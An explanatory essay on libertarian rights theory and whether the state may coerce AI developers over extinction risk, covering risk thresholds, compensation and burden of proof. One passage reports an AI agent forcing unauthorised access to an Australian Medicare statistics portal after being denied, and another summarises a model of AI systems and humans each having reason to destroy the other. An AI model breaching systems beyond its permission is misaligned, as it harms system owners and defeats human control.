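# Libertarian rights-based justifications for state action against existential AI risk

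## What libertarians believe about rights and the state, and why AI tests it

Libertarians think people may live as they choose so long as they leave others free to do the same, and that neither individuals nor governments may use force except to protect that freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, the label took on its present meaning in the mid-twentieth century, when liberals who disliked the growing economic role of Western governments adopted it. Libertarians today oppose redistributive taxation and most regulation of business.

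Libertarians object to the state interfering in voluntary dealings, and they also hold that people have strong rights against anyone who would kill them. Both commitments come from the same small set of ideas about rights. A government that halted the training of an AI model would seem to violate the first, because it would stop willing engineers from running machines that their employer had bought with willing investors' money. But some of the people who build the most capable AI systems warn that the technology could kill everyone.

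### Rights and the minimal state

Most libertarian arguments start from self-ownership, the view that people have the same rights over their bodies as owners have over their property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides these rights into control over how the thing is used, the power to transfer that control, immunity from losing it without consent, compensation for unauthorised use, and enforcement. Enforcement includes a right of prior restraint, which allows an owner to stop someone who is about to violate the right. A punch that would be assault in the street is permissible in a boxing match because the boxers have consented. Self-ownership also excludes any enforceable duty to help. A may not threaten B to make B rescue C, however badly C needs it, so a libertarian cannot restrain AI developers on the ground that they owe humanity a service.

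In the Mises Institute's *For a New Liberty*, the economist Murray Rothbard derived his whole system from self-ownership and a right to "homestead", which means to become the owner of unused natural resources by transforming them with one's labour. On this view, a company that honestly acquired its chips and data centres owns them as securely as a farmer owns a field he has cleared.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that led academic philosophers to take libertarianism seriously, treated rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do rather than goals to maximise. The two views differ when violating one right would prevent many other violations. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, is killing and burning its way through a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man the official knows is innocent. Someone whose goal was to minimise violations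 would punish him. Nozick called this position a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because people lead separate lives. Someone who visits the dentist accepts pain now for a benefit later, but a person sacrificed for others gets nothing back, and there is no larger social being to enjoy the gain.

To justify coercing AI developers, a libertarian of Nozick's kind therefore has to show that the development itself wrongs the people it endangers. If a developer neither violates nor threatens anyone's rights, the state may not coerce it merely to make other people safer, however many they are. A possible exception is coercion that would prevent "catastrophic moral horror", which Nozick mentioned in a footnote and left unresolved. Nor can the developer justify endangering people by pointing to the diseases that AI may cure.

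The non-aggression principle, which Rothbard made the central axiom of his politics, forbids anyone to start using force against another person or their property. It allows defensive force, and Nozick noted that a ban on aggression does not rule out such force even against an "innocent threat", such as a man whom someone has thrown down a well and who will crush the person at the bottom. He acknowledged that he was avoiding the detailed rules for such cases. Nozick did not apply the example to AI, but it suggests that a developer's good intentions would not by themselves rule out defensive force.

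A minimal state, also called a night-watchman state, protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing more. Nozick argued that no larger state is justifiable, and that a state may not force some citizens to aid others or forbid people an activity for their own good. On this view, a ban on some kind of AI would have to be justified by the danger to people other than the engineers and customers who knowingly accept it.

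### Four kinds of libertarian

Nozick represents natural-rights libertarians who accept a minimal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, in their view, people have rights before any government or social contract exists, and officials must respect those rights just as everyone else must. Nozick took seriously the objection that any state necessarily violates these rights by claiming a monopoly on force and making some people pay for others' protection. He answered that a minimal state could grow out of competing private protection firms without violating anyone's rights.

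The worry came from anarcho-capitalists, who begin with much the same rights and conclude that no state is legitimate. Nozick credited a long conversation with Rothbard, their leading figure, for the interest in anarchism that shaped the first part of the book. Rothbard regarded taxation as theft on a grand scale and wanted people to buy protection as they buy other services.

Classical liberals tolerate a somewhat larger state. The economist Friedrich Hayek is the usual example, and Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, is a recent one. Ball's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) applies the label to people with libertarian impulses who still want the state to invest in infrastructure, defend the nation and keep conditions stable for business. He calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity".

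Other libertarians, such as the legal scholars Richard Epstein and Randy Barnett, are rule-consequentialists, who defend firm rights because they think societies that observe them do better. This group overlaps with the classical liberals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes similar reasoning to Hayek. Rule-consequentialists can justify an exception for AI more easily than Nozick could, because anyone who defends economic freedom for its results must reconsider it in an industry where it might lead to extinction. Rothbard criticized this flexibility because he thought libertarians who weigh costs and benefits case by case would gradually abandon the principle.

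### Existential risk, loss of control and misuse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or property that falls short of extinction. These terms describe how bad the harm would be, while "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it would come about. In misuse, people use an AI system to do wrong, for instance to attack a hospital's computers or to develop a biological weapon. In loss of control, the system causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people who built or run it.

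A minor loss of control became public in September 2026. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York, Anthony Albanese disclosed that an agent run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as visiting websites and running code. This one reached both public and non-public files, but Albanese said the government did not believe it had obtained personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent had forced its way in after the site denied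 it information, although nobody had asked it to. He compared this to scaling a fence that was not particularly high.

Nobody was hurt, and Marles thought the files "not particularly sensitive". But the breach shows that an AI system can intrude on someone else's computer network without any person deciding that it should, which is awkward for a theory that explains wrongs by what people choose to do. The breach does not measure how likely extinction is.

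In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a law review article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein describe how a loss of control might become lethal. They model people and AI systems with conflicting goals as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Under present law, they argue, each side's best strategy would be to destroy or permanently disempower the other. The model supports only a conditional claim about what capable AI systems with goals of their own would have reason to do if anyone built them.

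Writers on AI risk often conflate a risk's severity with its cause. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, for example, uses "catastrophic" for risks from human misuse and "existential" for the idea that an AI will itself want to kill or enslave humanity. But terrorists could in principle design a plague with a model's help that ends the human species, and the Medicare breach was a loss of control that killed no one.

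Distinguishing the causes matters for rights because in misuse a human wrongdoer stands between the developer and the victim. Rothbard took an unusually strict view of such cases in Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an extract from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. He argued that a man who urges a crowd to burn and loot is not responsible for what the crowd then does, unless he conspired with them, because each member was free to refuse. By that reasoning, a company that sold an AI model in good faith to a future terrorist would seem not to be responsible for the attack. If control of the AI is lost, the company can't use this defence unless the AI system itself counts as a responsible agent, because no free human choice comes between the company's conduct and the harm.

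### The argument in five premises

The libertarian case for coercing AI developers has five premises:

1. Each person has a right that others not kill them.
2. Imposing a large enough risk of death on people violates that right or threatens to violate it.
3. Some AI development imposes such a risk on people who have not consented to it.
4. People may use force to stop violations of rights.
5. The state may use that force on their behalf.

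If all five are true, the state may coerce some developers. It does not follow that the state must do so, or that any particular law would be proportionate.

Very little has been written about libertarian theory and AI risk. Huemer (2020), a libertarian philosopher, is a rare exception who writes about existential risk in general and argues that freedom combined with advancing technology produces it. Ball has written about AI directly. Nozick and Rothbard, who supply most of the theory, wrote decades earlier about protection firms, muggers and the prohibition of alcohol. Much of the case therefore applies older texts to a problem they were not written to address, and the sections below mark where it does.

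None of the four kinds of libertarian rejects premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick treats the right against unprovoked killing as a model example of a natural right. Consequentialists would also accept this right, but for different reasons.

Libertarians disagree about premise 2. In the Mises Daily extract, Rothbard insisted that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and expressed in an overt act, before anyone may answer it with force. He thought that talk of mere "risk" gives would-be defenders an excuse to become invaders. His example was Prohibition, whose supporters argued that banning alcohol defended person and property because drinking made crime more likely. By Rothbard's standard, a company training a model in its own data centre has not yet attacked anybody. A commentator in Mises Wire remarks that many libertarians get confused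 over what separates a mere threat from an immediate one. Huemer gives a reason to doubt that immediacy is the right test, which is that a danger that looked improbable in advance may look imminent only when it is too late to stop.

Premise 2 includes the words "large enough" because if every unconsented effect on another person's body violated a right, a few harmless particles of drifting smoke would do so, and people could hardly act at all. Defenders of self-ownership such as the philosopher Eric Mack reply that a sensible theory leaves people some "elbow room", but they must then explain where it ends.

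Premise 3 is partly a matter of fact, and many libertarians reject it. Ball is sceptical of existential risk, though he concedes that one cannot prove a negative, and he opposes pauses and bans on AI development. But he supports state action against large-scale misuse, and he complains that most libertarians who fear a government takeover of AI have resorted to denying that even catastrophic risks exist. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary enormously, but a libertarian whose only objection is to premise 3 would have to change their conclusion if the evidence changed.

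Libertarians other than pacifists accept premise 4. Rothbard thought the pacifists' position incoherent, since a person who may not defend a piece of property does not fully own it. Those who accept the premise disagree about who is liable for a mistake. Rothbard would let police use force on a suspect, but would treat the officers as criminals if the suspect was not convicted. Under that rule, officials who raided an AI company would have to prove afterwards that it had been committing a crime. If the alleged crime was endangering everyone, and the raid succeeded, that might be very hard to prove.

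Anarcho-capitalists reject premise 5. They could accept the other four and conclude that threatened people may hire a private firm to shut the data centre down, as long as nobody is forced to pay for it. Rothbard held that a victim of aggression may not force a bystander to join the defence, and the same objection would apply to taxing the bystander to fund it. Nozick and the classical liberals accept premise 5 in principle, because they think the state exists to protect people against force.

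The most common doubts in current policy debate concern what officials would do with the power. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (2026), the journalist Rikki Schlott is suspicious of how suddenly the issue has become a popular cause. Ball shares the fear of state power but argues that security agencies will try to control advanced AI once they understand what it can do, so people who distrust the state should help define its role before that happens.

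## When imposing a risk violates a right

A gunman who shoots a stranger violates the stranger's rights on any libertarian view. A company that trains an AI model with some chance of killing the stranger is harder to judge, because the stranger may never be harmed. Premise 2 of the case for coercing AI developers is that imposing a large enough risk of death violates a right or threatens to violate one, but libertarians have found it hard to say how large the risk must be.

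### Nozick's missing threshold

Nozick called an act that enters the area a person's rights protect a "boundary crossing", and he admitted that acts that only risk a crossing pose a serious problem for a theory of natural rights. A theorist who holds that killing someone violates a right must also explain how small a chance of killing them violates it.

He considered a single cutoff probability for all harms, and then a cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse. The neatest version uses expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. An act violates a person's rights if

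p × h ≥ t

where p is the probability, h is a measure of the harm to that person, and t is a threshold that stays the same for all acts. Suppose death counts as 1,000,000 units of harm, a broken arm as 1,000, and t is 100. Then a 1 in 10,000 chance of death violates a right, and so does a 1 in 10 chance of a broken arm.

Nozick rejected this rule because he could find no principled value for the threshold t. The obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen, but this would make t tiny, because in the natural-rights tradition stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth ten million dollars, or a billion pennies, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody would reach the threshold. A theorist who sets t higher must explain why people may expose a stranger to an expected loss of thousands of pennies but may not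 take a single penny from the stranger.

Nozick also suspected that the question was badly posed. Probability runs continuously from 0 to 1, so a line anywhere in between will look arbitrary. In a footnote he suggested starting instead from considerations "perpendicular" to probability. These might give an independent reason to draw the line at a particular point, or they might make a line unnecessary, in which case the theory could forbid one act and permit another with a higher expected harm. He thought that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either type.

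### If every risk counts, or none does

Without a threshold, every unconsented risk would violate a right. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, illustrates the consequences with an imaginary pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories that makes people's skin itch once a year. The itch harms something they own. If rights protect people as strongly against an itch as against the theft of a kidney, the pollution is impermissible, and so is much of the world's industry and perhaps most use of fire. Sobel credits Peter Railton, whose essay *Locke, Stock, and Peril* argued that people who share an environment cannot sensibly think of themselves as living behind property lines that nobody may cross.

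The same reasoning covers risks that never cause harm. Sobel's companion paper, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, considers a plane with a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking down and crashing into a particular person below. If imposing that risk counts as an infringement, and every infringement is grave, nobody may fly. Nobody may throw a stick for a dog either, since it might hit a person out of sight, so a theory meant to protect liberty would leave people with very little of it.

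If the libertarian says instead that only actual harm violates rights, then someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at a stranger's head, pulls the trigger and hears a click has not violated the stranger's rights. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss a similar real case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two people carelessly fired in the plaintiff's direction and only one hit him. They find it arbitrary that luck should decide which of two equally careless people is liable, though they concede that this objection partly assumes its conclusion. A rule that applies only after actual harm is useless in the case of extinction, because no victim or court would survive to enforce it.

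In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski argued that the principle forbids even the smoke from a household fireplace, and that it can only permit all risks or forbid them all. Most people judge a risky act by the size and likelihood of the harm, the importance of the activity and the cost of a safer substitute, but the principle gives these considerations no weight.

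### Giving small risks weaker protection

Sobel traces the problem to two beliefs that libertarians have usually held together. One is that even the smallest infringement of a right counts. The other is that every infringement, however small, requires the same amount of social good to justify it, if anything can. A libertarian who wants people to be free to light fires has to give up one of these beliefs.

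The left-libertarians Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka have suggested exempting tiny harms or tiny risks from the principle that every infringement counts. They noticed that strict self-ownership would condemn a firefighter whose work sends a chip of stone into someone's hand a hundred yards away. Sobel objects that a minute increase in risk at the threshold would then turn a blameless act into a full violation. He adds that a government could, without infringing anyone's rights, hold a lottery that gave each citizen a small chance of having their organs removed, and that many people acting separately could each stay below the threshold while together making someone's death almost certain.

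He would rather give up the belief that all infringements are equally hard to justify. He proposes that taking a penny still infringes a right but is easy to justify. As an illustration, he suggests that an act causing N units of harm to the rights-holder might need to do at least 20N units of good to be permissible. A person may then borrow a neighbour's tennis racket without asking to fend off an attacker, but may not take a kidney to save a stranger.

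Many libertarians will reject what this implies. As Sobel points out, if small infringements are easy to justify, the state may sometimes tax people who will hardly notice the loss to help people in serious need. The political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen objects that a twenty-to-one rule would also permit severe harm to a few people whenever the gain to others was large enough. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem*, a column on her work, replies that the rule could apply only to trivial infringements, though the columnist does not endorse the idea. That restriction would still let people turn on their lights, but a developer would have to show that the risk from its model was also trivial.

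McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that people have a right not to have others impose even very small risks of harm on them, but that this right is not absolute. He imagines someone who urgently needs a little of an absent neighbour's medicine to survive. Taking it is permissible, but the taker owes compensation because it infringes the neighbour's property right. On his view, the good needed to justify an infringement rises with the burden on the right-holder. Very little good is needed to justify an ordinary drive, but speeding requires more, such as saving a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify exposing a person to a high level of radiation without their consent.

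McCarthy argues that people should not have to draw a line between high and low risks before they can speak of rights. His argument fits Nozick's description of the problem better than Nozick's solution, because McCarthy allows benefits to other people to outweigh a right. A strict believer in side constraints would have to accept some of the balancing that side constraints were meant to rule out in order to accept McCarthy's sliding scale.

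Neither account fully explains why imposing a risk needs justifying even when no harm results. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risking harm to people reduces their freedom by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who happens to miss them all has still lost the option of crossing safely. This argument should appeal to libertarians because it describes the wrong as a loss of liberty. A risk of extinction would be an extreme case, since a person could not avoid it by moving elsewhere.

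Mulkeen's own solution resembles the theories Nozick hoped someone would produce. She asks whether the person imposing the risk had a reasonable alternative. People cannot live without breathing out carbon dioxide and spreading germs, so they do no wrong by it, even if a neighbour objects. The Mises Institute column notes that her test also excuses risks people must impose to live a "normal" life, and that what counts as normal depends largely on social convention. But training a frontier model is not necessary for survival, or for a normal life under any plausible convention, so on her view a developer could not excuse the risk that way.

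### Walter Block on aircraft

Some libertarians think the difficulty is exaggerated. In *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory*, Walter Block (2019) defends Rothbard's position against the objection that planes violate the rights of the people beneath them. J.C. Lester would weigh the tiny risk to people on the ground against the much greater burden of a ban on flying, and tolerate the lesser imposition. Block says this weighing is unnecessary. He argues that everything carries risk, even walking down the street, since a pedestrian might collapse onto someone. His test is whether an activity amounts to a threat, and he thinks planes do not, given their safety record.

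Yet Block adds that if crashes per passenger mile quadrupled, and then quadrupled again, flying would approach or enter a grey area where risk turns into a forbidden threat. So he does have a threshold, and it depends at least partly on probability. He does not derive its location from the non-aggression principle, but leaves it to courts, which also settle how close a fist must come to someone's nose before that person may respond.

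Block is also far less permissive about some dangers than his remarks on aircraft suggest. Fegley and Dominiak report in *Property Rights and Gun Control* that Block and a co-author regard the mere possession of a nuclear weapon anywhere on Earth as aggression, which the law may prohibit. Fegley and Dominiak reject that conclusion, partly because they think it neglects property rights in land. Still, a follower of Block could hardly dismiss the danger from an AI model just because nobody has yet been hurt, and would need to show that the model is more like a passenger plane than a nuclear weapon.

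### A car trip, a revolver and an AI model

The disagreement over thresholds matters less if the risk from AI is well above any plausible threshold. McCarthy supposes, for illustration, that someone driving past a single bystander imposes a one-in-ten-million risk of death on her. The table compares this risk with forced Russian roulette, using one bullet in a 1,000-chamber gun, and with AI development at three possible levels of extinction risk. The last column applies Sobel's illustrative ratio of twenty to one, assuming the bystander has forty years left to live.

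| Activity | Her chance of death | Compared with the car trip | Good needed at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past her | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | About 40 minutes of life |
| Roulette with 1,000 chambers | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times | About 10 months |
| AI at 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times | About 10 months |
| AI at 1% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 times | 8 years |
| AI at 10% | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 times | 80 years |

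The threatened harm is death in every row, so only the probabilities differ. A threshold that permits the drive and forbids the roulette must lie above 1 in 10,000,000 and no higher than 1 in 1,000. Any threshold in that range also forbids AI at a risk of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. A libertarian therefore doesn't need to solve Nozick's problem exactly to judge these cases.

A developer could reply that whether a risk violates a right depends on more than its probability. McCarthy imagines a man who gets the same pleasure from a Sunday drive as from playing Russian roulette on his neighbour with a million-chamber gun, at the same risk to the neighbour. Many people would permit the drive and condemn the roulette. McCarthy thinks they are responding to the man's intentions, while Sobel attributes a similar contrast between roulette and flying to the good that flying does. AI developers look more like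 the driver on both counts, because they don't want anyone to die and their products may be very useful.

The last column shows the limits of justifying the risk by AI's usefulness. At 0.1%, AI would have to give each person at risk, on average, something worth about ten months of life, and a technology that sped up medical research might do that. At 10% it would have to give them eighty years, twice as long as the bystander expects to live. Different ratios would give different figures, but on any sliding scale the developer's case weakens quickly as the risk rises. An appeal to intentions helps the developer less. Otsuka has proposed that self-ownership should protect people only against being deliberately used as a means, but Sobel answers that this would leave them unprotected from a neighbour who blows up land next to theirs, foreseeing that the blast will kill them.

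The figures for AI also describe the risk from the whole industry, not one company. If ten companies contributed equally to a total risk of 0.1%, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is less than the roulette but still a thousand times the car trip. Nozick recognised that many acts may be harmless enough singly but dangerous together. Forbidding them all would be too strict, so someone has to decide which to allow. He noted that a society might permit mining and railways because they are valuable, even though they endanger passers-by as much as some forms of roulette. He couldn't say who would be entitled to make that decision without a central authority.

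A company might claim that it adds no risk because its rivals would build the same system anyway. Whether that is right depends on the baseline against which added risk is measured. Handfield and Pisciotta illustrate the problem with a hang-glider who lands in a field where someone is walking. The danger arises only because both of them are there, so one could attribute it to either. They suggest that negligence law in effect takes as its baseline a world in which nobody behaves carelessly, and attributes any extra risk to those who do. By that standard, two careless developers cannot each escape blame by pointing to the other, and a bystander does not contribute to the danger by going about her life.

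### How many people are at risk

For someone who starts from individual rights, whether a risk violates a person's right depends on the risk to that person, not on how many others face it. A bystander has the same complaint against a 1% chance of being killed whether she is the only person in danger or one of the roughly eight billion people extinction would kill. Endangering more people increases the number of complaints but does not make hers stronger.

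The number of people exposed does matter when each person's risk is small. McCarthy describes a man who can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, giving a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 risk each. Dumping it in the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from the pond, yet each person downstream faces only a tenth of the neighbour's risk. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is impermissible, so is using the river. A theory that recognises rights only against high risks cannot easily explain this, because it may imply that nobody downstream has a right against the risk. McCarthy's explanation is that a million small claims somehow combine into a strong one, though he concedes that theories of rights have no clear account of how claims add up.

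Libertarians who refuse to add up claims across separate people do not need that explanation in the AI case. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% or more, each person has as strong a complaint as the roulette player's victim. These libertarians would need to add up claims only if the risk to each person were far smaller, closer to the risk from a passing car.

The number of people exposed to a risk also affects consent. McCarthy allows people to impose a justified risk without permission when asking would be very burdensome, as it is for drivers. When the benefits are too small to justify the risk, only consent can make it permissible, however hard it is to ask everyone. An AI company that cannot get consent from eight billion people would have to justify the risk by its benefits or reduce it.

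### Whose probability counts

All of this assumes that the probability is known, as it is with a revolver whose chambers can be counted, but expert estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a factor of ten. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some of these outcomes would leave people alive, so the figure overstates the bystander's chance of death. Both sets of estimates predate the AI systems of 2026.

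A workable rule needs evidence that outsiders can check. If each developer could rely on its own estimate of the risk, the rule would reward wishful thinking. Relying on bystanders' estimates instead would let the most anxious person veto development. Fegley and Dominiak similarly criticise Block's argument about nuclear weapons for making aggression depend on whether other people say they feel threatened.

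Gerald Sauer (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, published in the Cato Institute's journal, tried to justify a threshold for imposed risks. He started from the respect people owe to one another's bodies and projects, and used normal human life expectancy to judge which risks are significant. He concluded that the courts may stop an activity that imposes an annual risk of serious injury of about 1 in 100,000 or more. They should leave a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 alone and seek a compromise at around 1 in 1,000,000. This comes close to what Nozick asked for in a footnote, a line justified by something other than the probability scale itself, although Sauer's judgement of which lifetime risks are trivial still rests on intuition.

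Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. That is about five times the level at which Sauer would allow a court to intervene. If six companies shared the risk equally, however, each company's share would fall just below that level, in the range where he recommended compromise. So the outcome can depend as much on how a court divides the risk among companies as on which expert's estimate it uses.

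Sauer would require those who create a danger to provide credible evidence that it is small, but only after objectors had persuaded a judge with relevant expertise that their concern was reasonable. The developer would then present its evidence to a panel of specialists. If the panelists' estimates fell on both sides of the permitted level of risk, they would have to devise a remedy that satisfied most of them that the developer was not clearly exceeding it. Rothbard demanded much more of objectors. In a passage that Block quotes with approval, he says that the law may act against low-level radiation only when someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that it causes harm. If the same standard applied to extinction, proof would come too late for the law to prevent it.

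New technologies are especially hard to assess. Geoffrey Sampson (1981), in *Liberal Objections to nuclear power*, criticised an electricity official's claim that nuclear power exposed each person to an average risk of about 1 in 2,000,000 a year. He argued that such averages are meaningful only after a technology has been stable for decades and most of the things that can go wrong have already gone wrong several times. Sauer suggested that developers of hazardous technologies could build a record by starting on a small scale in a remote place. An AI model is hard to test this way because software can be copied and can act at a distance over the internet.

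An October 2026 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what the burden of proof would mean in practice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training methods, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

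The review did not estimate the chance of extinction. A court that put the burden on objectors would probably let Anthropic continue, since METR, the most informed outside reviewer, agreed that the present risk was low. The company would have a harder time under Sauer's rule, which requires credible evidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 a year, because a low best guess is weaker than that. Anthropic would also have to make its case again for each more capable model, since METR's agreement depended largely on what the models could not yet do.

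## Forbidding risky acts and compensating those affected

Even when a risk is large enough to need a justification, others may not be entitled to forbid it. They could instead allow the act and make whoever does it pay for any harm, as the law does with ordinary driving. Nozick devoted a chapter to this choice. It matters for AI because a developer could offer to accept liability in return for being allowed to continue.

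Nozick's chapter starts from a weaker idea of rights than the rest of his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with two terms from legal theory. A property rule lets an owner refuse what others want to do, while a liability rule lets others act without permission if they compensate the owner for any loss. Side constraints sound like property rules, but in this chapter Nozick seems to presume only liability rules and then asks what could justify a ban.

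### Why payment is sometimes not enough

Nozick defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If everyone who crossed a boundary paid that much, it is not obvious what the victims could still complain about.

One difficulty is that offenders sometimes escape. Suppose a crossing brings a gain G to an offender who gets away with it, and the chance of capture is p. An offender who does not get away pays compensation C, suffers the distress D of arrest and trial, and covers the cost E of the investigation. The prospect of paying deters poorly when

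p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

After human extinction, the probability of arrest, p, would be zero because nobody would be left to make one. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but that reason is based on the value they place on their own lives, which may not match the value of eight billion others.

Paying afterwards also divides the gains unfairly. If a company would pay up to $10,000 for the right to do something to a man who would accept $2,000, any price in between would benefit both. But if the company may act first and then pay full compensation, it pays $2,000 and keeps the entire gain of $8,000. Nozick saw no reason why one side should always get the best possible price, and thought the way to find a fair price was to let the two sides negotiate beforehand.

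Nozick's most original argument concerns fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him the same sum if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victims for their fear, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid and never attacked. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts. He did not think this was true of every boundary crossing, since a man who knew that someone might borrow his car and pay him fully for it would not be afraid.

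Nozick discussed three further considerations more briefly: a system that lets people cross boundaries for a price treats the victims as means, some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and the person who causes an injury may be unable to pay. The last two are decisive for extinction. No payment can reach the victims. If a life is worth ten million dollars, eight billion lives come to 80 quadrillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world, so no developer or insurer could pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that where compensation is impossible, as it is for killing, Nozick's liability rule in effect becomes a property rule, and nobody may cross the boundary without consent.

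The argument from fear gives weaker support for the same result. Many people, including some who build AI, are afraid of what it might do, but Nozick noticed that fear can disappear when the probability of harm is low. He also wondered whether people who grew up among random assaults would learn to tolerate them. If so, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why assault is wrong. If the public stopped worrying about AI, this argument would weaken even if the models were no safer.

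### Three ways to treat a risky act

These arguments apply most clearly to acts that are certain to cross a boundary. For an act that only might, Nozick set out three options:

1. Forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm follows.
2. Permit it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually harms.
3. Permit it if whoever does it compensates everyone it puts at risk, whether or not harm follows.

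The second option costs the least to administer because most risky acts harm nobody and so lead to no claims. The third treats exposure to a risk as itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because exposure frightens people. Nozick thought this option fairer but enormously cumbersome, since somebody would have to measure every risk and pay every person who bore it. He compared the payments to the higher wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

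Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, objected to that comparison. A worker can refuse a dangerous job, bargain over the pay, and insist on more money if they are injured. Under the third option, someone who lives beside a hazard can only take the payment or move away at their own expense. Rabinowitz thought a fourth option was fairer, in which everyone at risk receives a payment and those who are harmed receive another.

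Nozick also considered the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person would accept the risk from other people's driving in return for being free to drive. This would avoid the cost of making millions of tiny payments, but Nozick pointed out that a child who dies in an accident never gets the freedom to drive in return.

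AI developers cannot easily rely on Fried's arrangement, because they impose almost all of the risk on others and bear little in return. By McCarthy's illustrative figure for the risk from a passing car, a bystander would have to drive past an AI engineer ten thousand times to impose on the engineer a risk as large as a 0.1% risk of extinction.

### Death as the hardest case

Nozick wrote that risks of death "present the hardest issues" for any of these schemes. The second option seems to fail because the dead cannot receive payment, and paying their relatives or a favourite charity does little for them. He suggested that if nothing can compensate for death, the next best course might be to pay everyone who bears the risk.

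But Nozick also found a way to rescue the second option. Suppose that whoever causes a death must pay ten million dollars to the victim's estate. People could sell the right to that payment to a company that buys many such rights, and spend the money while alive. If the chance of death is 1 in 1,000, the right is worth at most $10,000, and how far the price fell below that would depend on competition and interest rates. Nozick conceded that this would not fully compensate anyone who died, but he thought each person might find the arrangement reasonable in advance.

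The remedy works only if someone survives to pay and someone else survives to collect. A company that buys claims against a chemical plant can expect to outlive a few of the plant's neighbours. If AI killed everyone, there would be no company, no developer and no court. The most a buyer would offer for a claim is

probability of death × amount the buyer could then collect

and for extinction the second number is zero. The claim would be worthless whether the risk was one in a million or one in two. Much the same would be true if people survived but had permanently lost control to AI systems, because they could not count on any court to enforce the debt.

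The remedy could still work for smaller disasters. If a terrorist used a model to kill a thousand people, the courts would still be open and a large developer might be able to pay. For existential risk, only the first and third options remain, and the third would require paying nearly everyone alive in advance.

### When nobody can ask everyone

Nozick would permit some boundary crossings without consent. If the law punished people for accidents, even careful people could not feel secure. Asking for consent is also sometimes impossible or far too expensive, for example when the person affected has entered a monastery for six months under a vow of silence, or when nobody knows in advance who will be affected. In some such cases, he allowed people to act first and pay compensation later.

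A developer might use this concession to argue that training an AI model is one of the acts that may go ahead without consent, since no company can negotiate with eight billion people.

That argument reverses Nozick's logic. He held that acting first and paying later is permissible only if prior consent was impossible or very costly to get, but he added "But not vice versa," so meeting this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The act must also not cause the kind of fear he described, and he denied that marginal benefits could justify it even if the victims received more than full compensation. Most importantly, the permission depends on compensating the victims later, so it means little if nobody could do so.

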